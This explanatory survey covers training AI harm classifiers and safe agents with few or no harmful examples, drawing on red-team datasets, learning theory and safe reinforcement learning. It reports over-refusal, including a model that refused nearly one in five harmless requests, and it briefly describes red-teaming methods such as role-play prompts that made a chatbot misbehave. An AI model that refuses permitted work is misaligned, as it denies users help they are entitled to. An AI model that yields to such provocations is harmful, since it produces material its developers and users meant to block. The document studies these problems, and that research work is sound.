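# Can AI systems learn to avoid harm without harmful examples?

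## What counts as a harmful example

AI developers try to keep their systems from explaining how to build weapons, encouraging suicide, producing abusive images and causing other harm. Most of their methods use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits a set of examples. The work therefore tends to start with a collection of the material the developer wants to prevent. Someone has to read and label this material, which can be distressing. The law forbids making some of it, and a stored collection can leak or be used to train a harmful system. Researchers have looked for substitutes, including invented examples, imagined accidents and written rules. How well a substitute works depends partly on which tool the developer is building.

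### Three tools

A harm classifier is a model that labels text, images or other content as harmful or harmless, so that a system can block or refuse it. Engineers also call it a guardrail or a refusal classifier. It usually runs alongside the main model and checks the user's message, the model's answer, or both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people write a policy, collect thousands of examples that are safe or unsafe under it, and train the classifier on the labeled examples. The training data doesn't include the policy, so the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

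*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built such a classifier partly from its customers' messages. Picking messages at random turns up few harmful ones, since only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. So the team used the current version of the classifier to help choose which messages people should label next. They combined random messages with ones that had high harm scores and ones that scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. For rare categories, this found up to 22 times as many harmful samples as random sampling.

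Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. A red-team dataset is a stored collection of such attacks, often with the model's replies and ratings of how harmful they were. Developers use these datasets to test models and to train classifiers and reward models. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets, including red-team collections. About half were written by hand, in most cases by the researchers themselves. Language models wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets recorded people talking naturally to a model. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 drew wholly or partly on older ones, so a harm corpus (a stored collection of harmful examples from any source) can stay in use long after its release.

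A harm reward model scores answers by how harmful they are, and developers use the score to train another model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional method. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, provoked a chatbot into misbehaving. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the worse one. The harm reward model learned from these pairs to give every reply a single number. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then produced answers, and training shifted it toward the kinds that scored well. As a side effect, each conversation got worse as it went on, and Bai and colleagues concede that such data is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

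Other methods build the score differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a separate "cost" model on human comparisons of how harmful replies are, and on a label for each reply, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores an answer's safety *s* against a written policy, another scores its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A severe violation has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal may have *s* = 1, but its low *h* keeps the reward low. For a risky question, the highest reward goes to the safe part of a full answer, or to a refusal that offers the user something else.

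Bai and colleagues also trained some chatbots only to be helpful, which crowdworkers found far easier to provoke. A helpful-only model follows even harmful instructions because nobody has trained it to refuse. Developers have good reason not to release such a model, but it is useful in research. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one to write training data that an ordinary chatbot would have refused to write.

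### Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one of these collections with unusually full notes. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The researchers told them to get a chatbot to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", let them choose their own topics, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

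About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them used a template to earn money quickly, asking for an insult that starts with one letter and then with the next. The collection also covers only what its testers thought of trying. Nobody asked for a malicious program, although the models had trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's own staff found that the chatbot would misbehave when asked to play a villain, but the public data contains no attacks of that type.

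At each turn, the attacker picked the more harmful of two replies. At the end, the attacker rated the success of the whole attempt from 0 to 4, and by that measure about 35% of attacks worked. The team then trained a harm reward model on the pairwise choices, scored every reply with it, and used the worst score in each conversation as the overall result. Nearly half of all attacks (17,739) targeted a single model because the team needed its comparisons to train the reward model.

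Reviewers then reread 1,000 of the transcripts, with three reviewers for each, and did not agree very well. Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure. Some of the disagreement came from a lack of expertise, since a crowdworker can't easily tell whether bomb instructions would work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports that people's harm ratings swung by 100 points between prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. Human labels of "harmful" are therefore noisy, and a substitute that occasionally disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

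Ganguli and colleagues listed reasons for and against releasing their red-teaming data. In favour, they wanted to establish a norm of sharing red-teaming findings, and others could use the data to build classifiers and automate attacks. The data was also expensive to produce. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Against release, anyone could use the data to train a harmful model or find weaknesses in deployed ones, and it might upset readers, contain personal details or bring bad press. They published the transcripts in August 2022, after filtering out apparent personal information, but did not release the scoring model. They said they had made this decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

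*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) did build on it, using only the first human messages from Anthropic's conversations. A model from the researchers' own company, Meta, wrote new answers, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 pairs of message and answer. They judged 7,228 of the messages, more than half, to be safe taken alone, even though the people who wrote them were trying to cause trouble.

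### Five sources of training signal

A real example is harmful material that came from actual abuse, crime or ordinary use, not from a developer's request. The customer messages in OpenAI's classifier are real examples. An elicited example is material that testers drew out of a model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

A synthetic example is text or an image that a model generates for use as training or test data. Markov and colleagues started with almost no self-harm text, so they prompted the language model GPT-3 to write some, using a template that they filled in with a random narrator, time and type of text. People then labelled the output. Labelling seems to have mattered, because the classifier got worse when the team instead added unchecked synthetic text twice the size of its labelled set.

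A counterfactual example is a safe case altered just enough to become harmful, or an imagined course of events. An early version of OpenAI's classifier marked the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. To fix this, Markov and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which does not. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. They say the pairs force the classifier to rely on the combination of group and insult, since neither is enough alone.

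Description-only training teaches a system what to avoid from written rules, without harmful examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes close to this, because a developer gives it a policy at the moment of use and it classifies content by reasoning from that text. It follows the design of an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding agreement with expert judgments on labelling tasks. So although a new policy needs no examples, the skill of applying policies came partly from earlier examples. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

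A single dataset often mixes these sources. Llama Guard's training set pairs messages from an elicited collection with synthetic answers.

### What "generating the harm" can mean

People who say that a method avoids generating harm may mean any of three things. They may mean that no harmful event takes place, such as someone building a bomb or a robot hitting a pedestrian. They may mean that no person or machine makes a harmful text or image, whether or not anyone acts on it. Or they may mean that nobody keeps such a text or image, on a server or in a published dataset. A method can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

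| Source | Does the harmful event happen? | Does anyone make harmful content? | Does anyone keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Often, but not at the developer's request | Yes, users or offenders | Yes |
| Elicited | No | Yes, the model under attack | Usually |
| Synthetic | No | Yes, at the developer's request | Usually, though deletion is possible |
| Counterfactual | No | Only if someone writes or draws the altered case | Only if someone made it |
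| Description-only | No | Not to supply examples | No |

Anthropic's project avoided only the harmful event. Nobody built a bomb, although the distress of people who read such texts is also an event, if a smaller one. The chatbots still wrote thousands of harmful replies, which the company stored and published. A developer who trains on customer messages creates no new harmful content but still ends up with a collection of harmful text.

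Reinforcement learning is a less obvious case because the model produces the harmful text itself during training. In the method that Yuan and colleagues describe, the safety score comes from a written policy rather than from harmful examples, but it can lower the chance of an unsafe answer only after the model has produced one. Training therefore creates harmful text even if the developer deletes it straight away.

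Which of the three matters most depends on the harm. With weapons instructions, the worry is mainly that a stored copy could leak, while with child abuse imagery, creating it is itself a crime. Even a developer who has trained a system from rules alone wants to know how many harmful items it catches, and the direct way to find out is to test it on some.

### Measuring a classifier

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. Most classifiers give each item a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the classifier flags an item. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It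 is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula, where *p* is the base rate:

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

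Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful, and uses a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 95 of the harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 9%. The first row below shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one number.

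| Harmful conversations per million | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 68,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 64,600 | 932 | 98.6% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it from about 9% to almost 50%. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it ignores the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against AI-assisted fraud, shows precision varying more than tenfold across its cases, while the same detector's AUROC would not change.

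Both of the base rates in the table are realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. *ShareChat* (2025) collected real chatbot conversations and found toxic text from users in 6.8% to 9.7% of them, depending on the detector. Because base rates vary this much, a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what share of the test items are harmful. That share often differs from real traffic, and in Llama Guard's test set it was about half. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) handles this by recalculating precision at a base rate chosen to match deployment.

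Harmless examples therefore matter as much as harmful ones. Testing requires many of them, because a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% will make about one mistake on 1,000 harmless items, which is too few to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. Training requires them too, especially hard negatives, which are innocent requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) observes that many synthetic safety datasets contain too few hard negatives, and that a classifier that relies on keywords will turn away legitimate users. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to write down what their classifier should permit as well as what it should block, and they added pools of harmless queries to reduce false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a successor to that system, names data closer to real traffic as a likely improvement.

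The same trade-off appears when the chatbot itself refuses requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from Reflection AI, reports that the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful test requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, so nearly one in five harmless requests did not get a proper answer. More harmful examples would not obviously fix that. Ordinary harmless text is easy and legal to collect, but near misses take more work, because the writer has to know what counts as harmful to stop just short of it.

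## Theory: what safe examples alone can teach

The simplest way to do without a harm corpus would be to train only on harmless examples. Since the 1960s, learning theorists have studied what a learner can work out about an unknown set when it sees only members of that set. If the set is everything that is safe to say, their theorems apply to AI safety too. Whether safe examples are enough depends on the task, because a system that only has to keep its own output safe needs much less information than one that has to recognise harm in text from someone else.

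### Identifying a set from its members

Mark Gold's model of 1967 starts with a list of candidate sets, possibly infinite, which the learner knows. An imaginary opponent secretly picks one and reads out its members in any order, so that every member comes up eventually. After each one the learner guesses which set it is, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the set "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, its guess is correct and stays correct. Gold was thinking of sentences, so this literature calls the sets languages. It also calls their members positive examples, which here means safe ones. (Engineers who build harm classifiers use "positive" the other way round, for items flagged as harmful.)

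Suppose a system's possible outputs are the integers. The safe set is either all of them or all integers from −n upward, for some n the learner does not know. The learner has seen that 3, 50 and −12 are safe. Every candidate set that fits these examples contains −12 and every integer above it, so 60 must be safe. The table shows what one more example would add.

| Further example | Is 60 safe? | Is −1000 safe? |
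|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Can't tell |
| −2000, safe | Yes | Yes |
| −5000, harmful | Yes | Can't tell |
| −900, harmful | Yes | No |

With safe examples alone, the learner can settle −1000 only by seeing −1000 itself or something lower. If −1000 is harmful, that never happens.

The opponent can also stop the learner from ever identifying the set. It reads out 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". The learner must make this guess at some point, because if it never did, the opponent would count forever and "from 0 upward" would be the right answer. The opponent then reads out −1 and resumes counting up until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then does the same with −2, and so on forever. It ends up reading out every integer, so the true set is "all integers", but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often. This is a simplified version of a proof in *Language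 Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024).

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state it in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, each candidate needs a finite "tell-tale" set of members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. For "from −12 upward", the set containing only −12 works, because every smaller candidate starts higher. "All integers" has no such set, because any finite set of integers has a lowest member, and the candidate that starts there contains the whole set. Without "all integers" on the list, the learner would succeed by always guessing the candidate that starts at the lowest number seen so far. A single over-large candidate can prevent success because safe examples never contradict it.

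Gold also proved that a learner can identify the correct set from any countable list of candidates if the opponent reads out every item, safe and harmful, with a correct label. In the integer example, two labels can be enough. If −12 is safe and −13 is harmful, the learner knows the whole set. A harmful label on −5000 leaves many more sets possible. Near misses, which are harmful examples that closely resemble safe ones, are useful to developers for the same reason.

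### Producing safe output without finding the boundary

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task from naming the set to producing members of it that the learner hasn't seen yet. The learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. In the integer example this is trivial, because the learner can always add one to the highest number it has seen. Its outputs are safe from the first example onward, although it will never determine whether −1000 is harmful.

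"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite sets, including all the lists on which identification fails. Generating from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples can fail, because that candidate may contain the true set and more besides, and then no example will ever rule it out. The paper's method looks at the first *t* candidates after *t* examples. It calls a candidate critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. The critical candidates are therefore nested, each inside the one before. The true set eventually becomes critical, because any earlier candidate that lacks one of its members is ruled out when the opponent presents that member. From then on, the last critical candidate among the first *t* is either the true set or a part of it, and the learner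 generates from that candidate without ever finding out which it is.

To stay safe, the learner may draw its outputs from an ever narrower part of the true set. In the integer example, nothing ever leads it to go below the lowest integer it has been shown. A chatbot with the same limitation would refuse harmless requests because they resemble nothing in its training data.

The theorem also allows any finite number of mistakes, and each mistake by a deployed system is a harmful output. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes on a finite list of *N* candidates, or at most 10 for 1,024 candidates. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the learner outputs the unseen item with the most total weight among the candidates that contain it. When the next true example arrives, candidates that lack it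 drop to zero, and candidates that contain it but not the learner's output double in weight. Each mistake therefore doubles the weight of the true set. Because the total weight never rises above *N*, this can happen at most log₂ *N* times. For an infinite list, the number of mistakes can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the true set's position on the list, but only if the learner gives up earlier guarantees about when the last mistake happens.

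Learning in the limit also gives no signal when the learner has become safe. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) observes that the 2024 model never requires one, and proposes a stricter standard in which the learner must eventually certify that its output is valid. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, found that the number of examples needed can exceed any computable bound, even for simple families of formal languages. A guarantee that holds only in the limit is therefore too weak for a developer to rely on when releasing a product.

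### Judging output from someone else

Classifying harm is harder. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that sees correct statements and can query a language model. It has to decide whether the model ever hallucinates, which they define as producing anything outside the correct set. They prove that a detector can succeed in the limit on exactly those lists of candidates that meet Angluin's condition. Most lists don't meet it, so detection from correct examples alone is impossible for them. The proof doesn't depend on the statements being true, so the same result holds if "correct" is replaced with "safe".

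The proof uses a working detector to identify the set. The learner takes each candidate that fits the examples, treats it as a model's output, and runs the detector to check it for errors. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that is too large, and the examples eventually rule out any that is missing a member of the true set. The first candidate to survive both tests is the true set, so a general-purpose detector would do what Gold proved impossible.

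In the integer example, a model can output any integer, and it is harmless if all integers are safe and harmful otherwise. The opponent reads out 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector labels the model harmful, then reads out −1 and continues as before. If all integers are safe, the detector has wrongly labeled the model harmful infinitely often.

This result covers everything a model could produce. Judging a single item is easier in one respect. A filter that blocks −1000 until it sees −1000 or a lower number among the safe examples will eventually treat −1000 correctly, whichever set is the true one. However, a block can never be confirmed as final, and because the filter in effect refuses whatever is unfamiliar, it may be blocking infinitely many safe numbers at any given moment.

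Adding labelled wrong examples makes detection possible for every countable list. In the procedure Karbasi and colleagues give, the detector declares a model faulty if the model can produce any item labelled "wrong", and sound otherwise. If the model has a fault, a matching item eventually turns up, and if it has none, the detector never flags it. They take the result as support for training on human feedback, and call labelled wrong examples fundamentally necessary. That claim is slightly stronger than the proof, which shows that correct examples alone fail and that correct and wrong examples together succeed, but does not rule out some third kind of information, such as a written rule. The procedure also relies on a stream that eventually labels every possible item, and they leave open how many wrong examples a detector would need in practice.

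Li and colleagues examine a weaker signal: pairs in which one item is valid and the other is not, without labels showing which is which. Such pairs are useless if the valid items could be either the even numbers or the odd numbers, because the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on fit both possibilities. In other cases, the pairs are more useful than a list of valid items. Suppose exactly one item is harmful. Every correct pair must contain it, so the learner can find it by looking for the common member, even if a finite number of the pairs are wrong. The learner could not find it from a list of safe items that may include one mistake, because the list could contain everything in the world, which would fit every candidate equally well. Training on safe examples alone therefore depends heavily on those examples being safe.

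### When the training text is a mixture

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models training text that includes harmful passages, as real training text does. It defines a target language *K*, roughly what the system should be able to say, and a harmful language *H*, which may overlap with *K*. The learner sees labelled examples of both and must produce new items that are in *K* but not in *H*. If no items, or only finitely many, are in *K* but not in *H*, it must output a special symbol, which is in effect a refusal. An example from *K* can no longer be assumed safe, because the opponent may later reveal that it also belongs to *H*.

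They proved that safe generation in this model is at least as hard as identification, and so impossible in general, even though the learner sees harmful examples. A safe generator could be used to test whether one set, *A*, lies inside another, *B*, because it would fail to produce a member of *A* outside *B* only if there were none. Repeating the test for every pair would show which candidates contain which others, and the learner could then avoid choosing one that is too large, the mistake that makes it fail in Gold's model. Even a complete description of *K* and *H* isn't always enough, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether any of *K* remains after *H* is removed.

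The same work identifies conditions under which the task is possible. If every pairing of a candidate *K* with a candidate *H* leaves infinitely many safe items, the learner can assume the smallest plausible *K* and the largest plausible *H*, and generate items that are in that *K* but not in that *H*. The task is also possible if only finitely many items in *K* are harmful, because the learner eventually sees all of them, after which any new item from *K* is safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a very broad definition of harm can make safe generation intractable, while safe generation is achievable under narrow definitions. The impossibility result seems less worrying in practice, because it comes mainly from cases where there may be nothing safe left to say, which a general-purpose chatbot rarely faces.

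### Tolerating a few errors

All of these models require the learner to be exactly right in the end. In statistical learning theory, examples arrive at random, and the learner only has to keep its error rate low on typical items. Learning from one kind of example in this setting is called one-class or positive-only classification.

The integer example then becomes easy. The learner sets its cutoff at the lowest safe number it has seen. It never passes a harmful number, and it wrongly blocks only safe numbers below that cutoff. These are probably rare, since otherwise one would have appeared in the sample. Most problems are harder. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes results going back to Balas Natarajan's work in 1987 as largely negative. Learners fail even when a straight line divides the plane into a safe side and a harmful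 side, because the safe points don't show which way the line runs, and harmful points could lie just beyond them in any direction.

Whether safe examples are enough depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can split into safe and harmful in every possible way. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) restates the condition that safe examples are enough if the family of all finite intersections of the candidate rules has a finite VC dimension. Intersecting "from −12 upward" with "from −5 upward" gives another set of the same kind, so the dimension stays at 1. Intersecting half-planes gives polygons, which can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so the dimension is infinite. The condition applies to learners that may answer with a rule from outside the candidate list. For learners that must choose from the list,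 *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) disproved a conjecture by Natarajan about what is learnable.

Lee and colleagues found a way around the negative results. They give the learner a second sample, a reference collection of unlabelled items, and assume that anything common in real use is not too rare in the reference. In the simplest version, every kind of item must be at least *σ* times as common in the reference as in real use, for some constant *σ* between 0 and 1. Every family of rules with a finite VC dimension *d* can then be learned from roughly *d*/(*εσ*)² examples, with an error rate of *ε*. The unlabelled sample lets the learner roughly estimate how much other material a loose rule would let through, which it can't do from the safe examples alone.

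This result is of limited use for harm, for two reasons. First, the reference collection has to contain harmful items, because a category that is missing from it but present in real use violates the assumption. Nobody needs to find or label those items, but somebody still has to store them. Second, harm is rare. If 0.01% of messages are harmful, a rule that passes everything already has an error rate of 0.01%. To do better, *ε* must be below 0.0001, which makes 1/*ε*² more than 100 million. A stronger assumption about the reference sample reduces the requirement to about *d*/*ε*, or 10,000 times *d*, which is much more practical. Even so, a guarantee about average error offers little protection against attackers who look for the exceptions.

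Engineers face a similar problem in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) extends work from 2022 with several theorems showing that such detection is impossible under certain conditions, then argues that some of those conditions may not hold in practice. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data, because a detector cannot tell which source an item came from if both can produce it. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), detection can fail even without overlap, but several cases become learnable if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from problem to problem.

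Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. A request for help poisoning someone may use only common household words, and a harmless question about an obscure dialect may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Asking a mentor

Unfamiliarity is more useful as a signal to stop and ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that must respond to each input by either acting or asking a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, but the agent never observes these probabilities. Their product is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

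Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 and catastrophe is almost certain, even when the mentor would always have avoided it. The proof divides the inputs into many small regions, each with its own correct action. The agent never asks about most regions, so it has to guess there, and enough wrong guesses lead to catastrophe.

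The positive theorem also assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar inputs. Formally, using the mentor's action for input *x′* on input *x* may lower the chance of safety by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two inputs. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of policies, usually follows one that has agreed with the mentor so far, and asks for help when the input is far from every earlier query that led to the same action. The agent makes few mistakes because it learns, and each does little harm because it asks for help on unfamiliar inputs. As the number of rounds *T* grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help fall to zero.

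Regret and the share of rounds with questions fall slowly if describing an input takes many numbers. With *n* numbers per input and *T* rounds, regret shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). For a million rounds and *n* = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 0.01 and the agent asks in 10% of rounds. For *n* = 10, regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks in 72% of rounds. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is very weak for them unless a much simpler description of the input will do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

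Learning from a mentor still requires some harmful examples. If the only choices are to answer or refuse, a mentor who refuses has in effect labelled that request as harmful. But nobody has to write a harmful answer, and labels are needed only for requests that actually arrive.

### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility results come more from requiring exactness than from having a malicious opponent choose the order of the examples. Karbasi and colleagues say that theirs also holds when the examples arrive at random. In the integer example, a learner shown random safe numbers can never determine whether the safe set has a lower limit, but it soon has a filter that is right about nearly every number it is given.

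The candidate list matters too, because it represents everything the learner knows in advance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that any finite list is identifiable in the limit from members alone, although no fixed number of examples is always enough. A learner choosing between "all strings" and "strings of even length" may still be unsure after seeing a million even-length strings. A written rule can do more than a million examples here. Telling the learner that numbers below −200 are unsafe and all others are safe leaves only one candidate, and nobody has to supply a harmful number. Imagined failures, which a later section covers, could provide negative labels without any real accident.

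The theorems assume a learner that starts with the candidate list and nothing else. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about poison, cruelty and fraud, including people's reasons for objecting to them. Safe examples or a short rule may only have to point it to a concept it already has, and none of these proofs rules that out. Success with such a model wouldn't contradict the proofs, because the text that taught it the concept almost certainly included harmful examples. A fair test of learning from safe examples alone would need a model whose pretraining text contained no harmful material.

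## Simulated agents that learn from imagined failures

Robots and game-playing programs are a better test of this question than language models, because most of them start with no information about danger and researchers can count every failure. Many of these agents learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, so they can learn that a cliff is dangerous only by going over it, usually many times. Several teams have tried to move those failures into a simulation or to stop them just before they happen.

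### Showing a person what might happen

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe ReQueST, a method in which a person judges events that never took place. First, a program learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. Given a situation and an action, this model predicts what happens next, so it can generate imagined sequences, called trajectories. Second, a person labels each step of some imagined trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. Third, the agent uses the environment model to predict where its actions would lead and the reward model to score the results, then picks the best plan.

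The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks. Each network estimates how likely a step is to be good, unsafe or neutral, and the program averages the estimates. In a navigation task, a good step is worth 1, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0. A step with a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scores −1.

Because the person's time is expensive, the program searches for trajectories worth labelling, using four criteria:

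- The four networks disagree most about the trajectory, so a label is likely to change the reward model.
- The predicted reward is as high as possible. If the person sees nothing good in the trajectory, the reward model has an error that the agent would have exploited.
- The predicted reward is as low as possible, which supplies examples of unsafe states that would otherwise be rare.
- The trajectory is as different as possible from those the person has already labelled.

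For each criterion, the program looks for the trajectory *τ* that maximises *J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*), where *J* is the score on that criterion and *p* is the trajectory's probability under the environment model. A large *λ* keeps the trajectories realistic by penalising improbable ones, and setting *λ* = 0 removes this penalty.

The navigation task used a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started training in the corner near the goal, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two baselines whose queries covered only places the agent actually reached in training, either by following the current reward model or by moving at random. Neither baseline learned to recognise any unsafe states,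 and their agents failed 75% of the time.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement for this task by hand instead of learning them, and they set *λ* to 0, so ReQueST could request labels for any point on the map, including the trap. A program with access to the right answers replaced the person. When the test started from the same corner as training, the baselines did as well or better. Labelling random points on the map also worked, but needed more labels. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn to avoid a place it has never visited, if there is already a way to depict that place.

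A car-racing game was a harder test because the program had to learn the environment model from images. ReQueST again beat the baselines, and dropping the lowest-reward criterion hurt performance most, since that criterion supplied most of the examples of leaving the road. But the environment model was learned from random driving, during which the car can leave the road. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that one environment model can be used for many later tasks, so the random driving doesn't have to be repeated for each one. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations instead.

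### Real people and a 3D cliff

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried that suggestion with real people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall. They produced about 15,000 trajectories, from which a neural network learned to predict the next video frames.

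Judging imagined clips took another 10 hours of work. A contractor watched each clip and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment, dropping the curve to its lowest value whenever the agent got too close to the edge. The first 500 curves covered random behaviour. The next 200 covered clips that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward, the only two of the four original criteria that this version used.

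Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which led to more than 900 falls even in the best case. The contractors caused all of ReQueST's falls in training by accident. The safer agent was also less capable. It ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

In a second round of training, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the environment model, and collected new judgments on its imagined clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as the first. It had learned to avoid falling even though neither it nor its environment model had been given a recording of a fall.

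This probably worked because the edge is visible from a distance. The contractors marked the approach to the edge as bad, so the environment model only had to depict that. Rahtz and colleagues note that this would fail for a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because the situation goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, with no near miss to label. They suggest having the robot practise with plastic cups.

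They also chose some settings by testing the agent in the "real" arena, which they say nobody could do safely in the real world. The count of training falls excludes these tests. Their environment model wasn't accurate enough over a whole episode to replace these tests.

### Stopping the agent just in time

A person can also let the agent attempt dangerous actions and block them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on Atari video games. A human watched the agent for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over permanently. The blocker is in effect a harm classifier for actions, and its harmful examples are real attempts that the human blocked.

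The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own defensive barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while an agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths still occurred, but the rate fell from about 5,000 to about 100 per million frames.

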